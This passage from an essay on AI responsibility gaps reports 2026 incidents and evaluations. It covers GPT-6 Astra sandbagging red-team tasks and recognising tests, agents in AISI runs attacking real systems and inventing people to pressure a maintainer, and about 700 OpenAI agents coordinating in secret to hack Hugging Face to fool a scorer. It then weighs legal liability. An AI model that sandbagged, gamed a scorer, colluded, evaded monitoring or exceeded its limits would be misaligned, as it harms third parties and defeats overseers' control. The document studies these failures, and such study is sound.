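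Two months later, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. This is close to the example in the system card. Before the release, AISI had looked for cases of Astra sabotaging safety research and found none.

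The cause of the decline is uncertain. Forkast links it to a new design in which the model repeats some of its internal processing. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which it says grew during training. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI warns that if future models decline as much as Astra did, it will probably soon be far less confident that it can detect many kinds of misconduct.

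The engineers Matthias described had no written reasoning to read. People can read Astra's reasoning, so they can still learn more about Astra than he expected anyone to know about a learning machine, but they can learn less from its reasoning than they could from Sol's.

### Steady averages and surprising behaviour

People can predict how capable the best models will be on average much better than how a particular model will behave. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best model of September 2026 should have scored about 166, and Astra scored 167.

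Forecasts about a single test are less reliable. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the test was easier than the one AISI had made its forecast about.

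Models do not consistently behave better or worse as they become more capable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although GPT-5.6 was more capable. Astra was more capable still, but did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests.

Two similar tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. After its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI also set difficult hacking tasks, but in a setting that appeared to include internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed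 an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Someone who had read only OpenAI's result would have wrongly expected Astra to behave better than Sol in AISI's test.

Some behaviour appears only after testing. Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before deploying agents based on it widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while the company was using and monitoring the model.

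Some evidence also suggests that serious failures are rare. Anthropic discovered four incidents in which its models had reached real systems during hacking tests. It then scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan picked out. Claude found the same four incidents but no others as serious. The search could miss failures that did not involve the internet, and it relied on Claude to recognise those that did.

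AISI used earlier incidents to design its test of Astra, and thinks this method could find many more failures of known types. It calls detecting new types "an urgent and open technical question". Past incidents make similar ones foreseeable, but not failures of a new type.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

A developer might test an agent on 3,000 tasks and see no harmful errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without an error is

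(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an agent makes a harmful error in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that it makes none in *n* tests falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. They treat 3/*n* as the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a harmful error, the agent may still make one in every 1,000 tasks. A company whose agents do 500,000 tasks a day could then harm 500 customers daily.

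Larger tests leave less risk of undetected misconduct, but the remaining risk is still considerable. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent and simulated how Astra would have continued them. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4, where 4 meant misconduct that was part of a broader plan, and gave no 4s. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, or about 28 cases a day if Astra handled 500,000 tasks a day.

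The monitor found 34 cases in which Astra's behaviour reached level 3, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it. In one case, the user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. At the same rate, 500,000 tasks a day would produce about 314 such cases. Sol had 73 cases on the same tasks, so Astra was clearly better by this measure. But the monitor judged misconduct from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning had become less revealing.

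All these figures also assume that real use resembles the tests.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported evidence that awareness of being tested made OpenAI's models less likely to act covertly. Test results may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in real use.

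Apollo had three days to test Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies in either direction, because the testing time was short and Astra often showed awareness of being tested. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning referred to being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

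Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of a developer's 3,000 tests. Only the other 1,500 give evidence about how it behaves in real use. The error rate in real use could then be one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, which at 500,000 uses a day means 1,000 harmful errors a day instead of 500. If the model recognises all the tests, they put no upper limit on the error rate. The developer cannot be sure how many tests the model recognised, because a model may respond to clues that it is being tested without mentioning them.

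Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol when OpenAI left out the simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. This is some evidence that Astra wasn't behaving better just because it recognized the tests, provided the models usually say so when they notice one.

It is difficult to disguise tests from AI systems. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

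Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded they were, it might leave real targets alone. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated can therefore still damage real targets by mistake.

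### How long agents work alone

Control depends partly on how often a person can intervene. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model can complete half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, though in March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models precisely.

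An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It may finish them much sooner than a person would, and because it fails the other half, the horizon does not imply that people should leave it alone with such tasks. Some agents do run for about that long, however. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours, during which the model chose its own route through the network.

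### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI had agents based on seven models try to break into two simulated computer networks and find protected data, so that it could compare the networks. Over 122 runs, it gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The public does not get the models in this form.

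AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to other situations because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

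In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it thought several attempts had come close to succeeding.

The agents' behavior was partly due to their instructions. In some runs, a mistake made the task seem impossible to complete within its intended limits, although in others an agent had everything it needed and went beyond those limits anyway. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet.

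The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security system detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the runs as they happened. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, and could have done so at any point in those three days if it had known what the agents were doing.

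Whether AISI could have foreseen the incident depends on how the harm is described. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI had announced that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests by taking forbidden actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. But AISI says it did not anticipate that internet access would lead agents to target real people. A lawyer for the maintainer would compare the case to *Hughes* and describe the harm as a familiar kind of cheating, while a lawyer for AISI would compare it to *Doughty* and describe the harm as new.

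### Clearer instructions and unanswered questions

AISI then built a simulation of this danger and tested Astra in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated everything Astra encountered, so it could not harm anyone. AISI again switched off the hacking filters.

OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's own report, gives a lower figure than 29.2% for Astra's attacks, but it shows how much the instructions mattered. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The clearer instructions removed about 97% of the violations. A user who could have stated such limits in one sentence but left them out has a weak excuse, though even a careful user cannot rely on them completely.

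Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking before acting gives an agent's owner a chance to refuse only if someone is there to read the request.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

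Unlike AISI's agents, which went beyond their instructions, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* often went wrong by following instructions from people they weren't working for. The study gave six agents their own email accounts, persistent memory and wide control over isolated computers. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

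The study describes 11 cases in which researchers found weaknesses in AI agents. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In five other cases the agents resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge the sender of an email. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example to prove each, the study cannot show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

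The agents were less independent than the researchers expected. They could set themselves tasks and work through them, but they rarely did so without explicit instructions. Even an agent told to act autonomously kept asking what to do next. Humans started most actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run. In many of these cases, another person took control from the owner by giving the agent orders, and that person is an obvious candidate for blame.

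### Better controls that arrive late

By OpenAI's own measures, Astra is easier to keep within limits than the company's earlier model, Sol. When a second AI model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When agents met a barrier such as a denied request for access, Sol looked for another way in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In office tasks designed to cause trouble, Sol produced a harmful result, such as an unauthorised payment, 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. A policy telling the agents when to ask for approval reduced these rates of harmful results to 8.0% and 3.0%. Inside OpenAI, a monitoring system now covers all of Astra's work with tools and alerts staff who can stop the model.

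OpenAI introduced many of these controls only after the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to Help Net Security, AISI warns that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

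Premise 3 of the argument for a responsibility gap, that makers and operators cannot predict or control what a machine has learned to do, is therefore too strong as a general claim. Control has improved, though more slowly than the models' abilities, and a developer that could have limited an agent's access or watched it more closely cannot use lack of control as an excuse. It has become harder to understand a model from its written reasoning, at least at OpenAI, and so harder to notice when control is needed. Nobody can yet measure how well people predict new kinds of misconduct, because testers look for failures they have already imagined and models often recognise the tests. Makers and operators can therefore plead ignorance more plausibly than lack of control, but only for harm unlike anything that agents have done before.

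## Who is responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this or noticed it at the time. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published their own findings. Both accounts are detailed enough to show where the main views on responsibility lead to different conclusions.

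### What the agents were doing

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent's instructions were to attack a program through one specific flaw, and included a warning that other methods would not count. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

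Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot break into 30–40% of the programs through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

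In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues inferred from the agents' messages and written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. On either account, the agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found their answers.

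Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

Some facts remain uncertain. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigators looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour and how well the safeguards worked. They had far too many records to read, so they searched them using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

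### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Staff at OpenAI had seen three warnings before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store to exchange messages and move through the network. They decided that the run could continue.
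- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the package store crash, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down and fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

Other warning signs became public only after the break-in:

- On 13 May, an agent had used a stranger's leaked access token to search Hugging Face for a file. On 26 May, other agents had used six leaked tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI reported both events in August.
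- The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal had taken place in June.
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The incidents at other companies show that the danger was general, but OpenAI could not have learned from incidents that nobody had disclosed. The leaked tokens are stronger evidence against OpenAI, because its agents had used them during its own training runs. The knowledge condition covers what OpenAI should have known, and a company that finds its agents on the internet without permission has good reason to investigate what they did there.

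California sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called it unprecedented. Both descriptions can be right. Nobody predicted that 700 agents would organise an attack on Hugging Face to fool a scorer that did not exist in the form they expected. Even one of the outside investigators wrote a personal post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped their limits before, and that these agents were skilled at hacking and had no filters. It could therefore have foreseen the general kind of harm, which was that agents might escape again and misuse somebody else's computers.

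It was less foreseeable to any one person. The team that saw the message board in May was not in charge of the response on 5 July, and the leaders who were in charge did not understand that agents had been communicating or why it mattered. The company as a whole had the information it needed but had not brought it together.

### How the different views apply

Much about the break-in supports Matthias's argument. Nobody wrote the plan of attack, which emerged from exchanges among agents that had begun with different tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. But his conclusion holds only if nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm, and OpenAI could have stopped the runs on 27 June or left them switched off on 7 July. The case looks more like the problem of many hands, as in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster.

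Some of the agents' reasoning also bears on whether a machine can deserve blame. One agent refused to join because the attack was "clearly unethical". Another noted that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A human who did the same would seem guilty. Sparrow would reply that writing such sentences does not make an agent capable of being punished. Nobody has proposed putting the agents on trial.

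One could trace responsibility to several earlier human decisions at OpenAI: to test the models without filters, to let the June run continue and to restart testing in July. OpenAI had a good reason to test without filters, since a test with them on would not have measured what the models could do. The restart is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure.

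Under Himmelreich's definition of control, OpenAI controlled whether it exposed outsiders to the risk of an attack, but not whether Hugging Face was attacked. The attack would not have happened if OpenAI had not restarted the tests, but restarting them did not guarantee it, since the agents might never have found one another or might have chosen another target. OpenAI is responsible for exposing outsiders to that risk, and would be even if the agents had not broken into anything.

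Responsibility may also extend to how the agents were trained before July. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly looked for weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools did not work, and sometimes received a reward for it. In one case an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high score. METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether training caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If it did, the people who designed the rewards share responsibility with those who ran the tests, although OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed.

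The tests also failed both conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. The researchers wanted to learn whether agents could use a particular flaw, but the agents responded to what they thought a scorer would accept, so their behaviour did not track the researchers' reasons. The tests failed the tracing condition because those who decided to resume testing did not understand what the agents had been doing. Unlike a theory of blame, this account would have given grounds to criticise OpenAI in May, before anyone was harmed.

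OpenAI now says that AI systems must remain under "meaningful human control", and some of its changes fit the two conditions. It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It has also clarified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

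### Carelessness and strict liability

Hugging Face would have a strong negligence claim against OpenAI. OpenAI already had software that monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents by reading their written reasoning, but it did not run this software on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI had to switch off the hacking filters to get a meaningful result, but monitoring the agents' reasoning would not have spoiled the test.

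OpenAI has also made causation easier to prove by saying that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its lawyers could reply that an alert would not necessarily have stopped the attack, since staff had let the run continue after the alert on 27 June. That might weaken the argument about the missing monitor, but it would also draw attention to the staff's mistake in letting the run continue.

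California's Assembly Bill 316 would prevent OpenAI from defending itself there by saying that its agents had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that others were partly at fault, because the agents used tokens that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online and software flaws that the makers had not known about. A court might reduce OpenAI's share of the damages for this, but the exposed tokens do not explain why OpenAI was not watching its agents.

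If OpenAI were strictly liable, neither the warnings in May and June nor the missing monitor would affect its liability. The existing strict liability for defective products suits this case badly, because OpenAI had not sold the research model to anybody and Hugging Face was not using it. The European product law would not help Hugging Face either, because it is a company. A rule like the one for tigers would cover the case, since that rule applies even if the animal was never for sale.

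### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's servers, but it is harder to say which person or company accessed them in the legal sense, and whether they did so intentionally.

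No human at OpenAI intended the attack. One agent wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized", which would be strong evidence of intent if a human hacker had written it. A prosecutor could instead point out that OpenAI's staff knew agents had escaped their limits and that restarting the tests might let it happen again. This makes OpenAI look reckless, but recklessness is not enough for a crime that requires intentional access.

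A court using Gervais and Nay's method might reach a different result, because it could treat the agents' conduct as the company's own. But their main precedent is contracts made through electronic agents, which usually fall within the kind of business the owner wanted the agent to do. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack test programs and had told them not to use any other route.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first US federal appeals court to apply the law to AI agents, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued, and a lower court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's website. The appeals court lifted the ban, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites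 Under CFAA* (2026).

The ruling does not settle the Hugging Face case. Amazon's customers had sent the assistant to a website where they had accounts, but nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Perplexity also only supplied the tool, which its customers used, whereas OpenAI both made and ran its agents. If the ruling means that whoever gives an agent its task accesses the computer, it counts against OpenAI. If it means only that a company is not responsible for access merely because it made the agent, it does not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI also ran the agents.

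Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it. The court was also deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win. Because it decided that Perplexity had not accessed anything, its decision gives little guidance on when an agent's owner acts intentionally. In 2016, the same court ruled in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that Facebook could withdraw a company's permission to use its site even though users had shared their passwords with that company. Hugging Face's users had not knowingly shared anything with OpenAI's agents, so a claim that the agents had permission would be even weaker.

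### Lawsuits and investigations

Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, has said it will not take legal action. The chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) then sued OpenAI on 29 September because its founder thought it important that "somebody do it".

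LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law, which also prohibits intentional access without permission and which the Ninth Circuit considered in the Perplexity case. LASST says it was harmed because it had to spend time explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. It does not claim that anyone hacked it. If a court finds this harm insufficient, the case could fail without a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

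Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST argues OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida's attorney general, in a wider case about ChatGPT's safety, alleges that OpenAI's agents attempted dozens of intrusions without the company knowing. The first allegation helps to prove intent, and the second helps to prove poor supervision. Both may be true, because OpenAI could have known that its agents were misbehaving without knowing where they had gone, but that would again suggest recklessness or carelessness more than intent.

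California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He avoids much of the difficulty about intent by relying on consumer law and public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a large number of people. He says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighed its social value. The second claim resembles Porter's question of whether the purpose of using a machine justified the risk.

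OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). This is a fair point about equal treatment, but it is a poor defence to the claim that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI can be expected to know about a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

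California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI's two named organisations would together owe $3.5 million if the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, or $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents instead. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its testing. For a company of OpenAI's size, having to change its testing would probably matter more than the penalties.

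A lawsuit can also make OpenAI explain itself. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that disclosing evidence might produce a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI has already answered many questions voluntarily, but it chose what the outside investigators could examine. It would have less control over what a court ordered it to disclose, although a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence private.

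By 17 November no court had decided whether OpenAI had broken the law in the California case. Other investigations may go further. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry.

### Without a warning, or without an operator

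Two variations of the case each change one fact to show how much each view depends on it. In the first, no agent had ever escaped from a test before July 2026. In the second, somebody who cannot be identified downloads a free model and runs the agents on rented computers.

| | Actual case | No earlier warning | No traceable operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility gap** | Unlikely, because OpenAI had warnings | Possible if OpenAI took every reasonable precaution | Unlikely, but the responsible person is unknown |
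| **Tracing** | Mainly to the restart on 7 July | To the decision to test without filters | To the operator, and perhaps the developer |
| **Meaningful human control** | Both conditions failed | Tracking still failed | Unknown for the operator |
| **Negligence** | Strong claim against OpenAI | Weaker claim, based on the missing monitor | No one to sue, except perhaps the developer |
| **Strict liability** | OpenAI pays | OpenAI pays | Nobody pays unless the developer is liable or there is a fund |

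Even without the warnings, OpenAI would have a weak excuse, because it would still have been testing models skilled at hacking with their filters off and without a monitor that it was already using elsewhere. It could plead ignorance convincingly only if it had run the monitor, tested its barriers thoroughly and seen nothing wrong. Simpson and Müller would then compare it to the engineer whose sound bridge collapsed in an exceptional flood. Hugging Face would have no negligence claim, but OpenAI would still owe it an explanation and, under strict liability, compensation.

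In the second variation, somebody started the agents and may well be to blame, so this is not a responsibility gap in the philosophical sense. But an unknown person cannot explain anything, pay compensation or obey a court order. The operator could have remained unknown in July if the agents had belonged to someone other than OpenAI. OpenAI found Hugging Face access tokens in the agents' files and contacted the company, and the two then compared their evidence, whereas an anonymous operator would have had strong reasons to stay silent.

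Hugging Face might then sue the developer who had published the model. The developer might be negligent if it knew that the model could hack and released it without reasonable safeguards. But the developer could not have stopped the attack once the model was on other people's computers, and the operator's misuse might break the chain of causation. Hugging Face would also be in an awkward position if the operator had downloaded the model from Hugging Face's website. Such a case may soon arise, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities before long.

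## Whether it matters if no one can be blamed

Suppose legislators arranged for insurers and public funds to compensate everyone harmed by an AI system, without proof of fault. The family of the diabetic woman who died because of her insulin pump would be paid within weeks. They might still want something more, and philosophers disagree about whether they would be missing anything important.

*Responsibility Gaps* points out that such gaps can make it hard for victims to get apologies, explanations and compensation. But even a blameless manufacturer can answer for the harm and apologise, so blame is the only thing victims would still lack. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that a key question in the debate is how much "reactive attitudes" matter. These are feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, that people have in response to how others treat them.

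### A wish to punish when nobody deserves it

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), treats compensation as the easier problem. He is more concerned about retribution, making wrongdoers suffer in proportion to what they did because they deserve it. He argues that when people suffer harm, they look for somebody to punish. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, even if each is safer than a person. But, like Sparrow, he thinks often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve blame, or at least not as much as seems fitting for a death. People will then want a punishment that nobody deserves, a mismatch Danaher calls a retribution gap.

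The psychological evidence he cites suggests that the desire to punish is strong. People in all societies punish, and in experiments they punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. Some say they favour deterrence but in practice punish according to what the offender deserves. Money may not satisfy this desire. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people were unhappy that banks only paid fines, and demanded punishment for individual bankers.

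Danaher expects three consequences. People may punish a scapegoat. They may also lose trust in a legal system that convicts nobody, and some may take revenge themselves. Finally, Danaher sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, who may find it easier to persuade the public that punishment should serve other purposes.

One way to close the gap would be to treat company executives like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. Danaher replies with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Americans executed for war crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Punishing an executive on this basis could be just as unfair.

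People might also take out their anger on the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher cites experiments in which people held a robot more responsible if it was more autonomous or looked more human, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. A company could exploit this by selling humanoid robots that explain very little, so that customers blame the robot instead.

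A strict believer in retribution could object that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this as a point about justice, but he warns about what people will do when they want a punishment that would be unjust.

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) mentions another reply, by the philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld, who questions whether people should trust this desire for retribution. He argues that anger at wrongdoers may have evolved because punishing them had useful effects, such as deterring others. If so, people would feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not they did, so the feeling is not evidence that they do. Kraaijeveld does not claim to have refuted every argument for retribution, but he thinks people have a duty to control the feeling when a robot has done harm and nobody is to blame. They could rehearse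 a plan, such as "If I cannot identify anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is inappropriate."

Kraaijeveld's argument does little to refute Danaher's predictions, because people may act on a feeling even if it is unreliable. His advice would prevent scapegoating only if many people followed it, and a grieving family is unlikely to rehearse the plan. Gogoshin is more convinced by Königs, who suggests that the law can satisfy the public's desire for justice with sanctions meant to prevent future harm. For example, a regulator could ban the insulin pump until its maker made it safer. That might satisfy some families, though the anger at the banks suggests that others would still want a person punished.

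### Sparing people a tragic choice

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Danaher has in mind choices in which every option violates a serious obligation. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, who will both die without it. She may have good reasons to save the younger patient, but she will still feel that she has failed the older one.

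Danaher explains this feeling with an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If someone thinks she got married on a Friday and then finds out it was a Saturday, she gives up the false belief. But if she wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, she may still wish she had seen New York. In the same way, Williams thought, an obligation that a person did not fulfil still troubles her.

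According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by pretending they are easy, accepting responsibility for them, or passing them to somebody else. Passing them to another person only moves the burden. Facebook's moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that its users do not have to, and some of them suffer for it. A machine could decide, without suffering, which patient gets a ventilator. But the doctor benefits only if people do not blame her for the machine's decision.

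Danaher adds that people should delegate a tragic choice only to a reliable system that takes the competing obligations into account, and should still make enough difficult decisions themselves to stay good at it. His argument applies only to tragic choices, and most of the cases that philosophers and lawyers worry about do not involve one. The company that ran the business park could have saved electricity without spoiling anyone's medicines, and no conflict between two serious obligations led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

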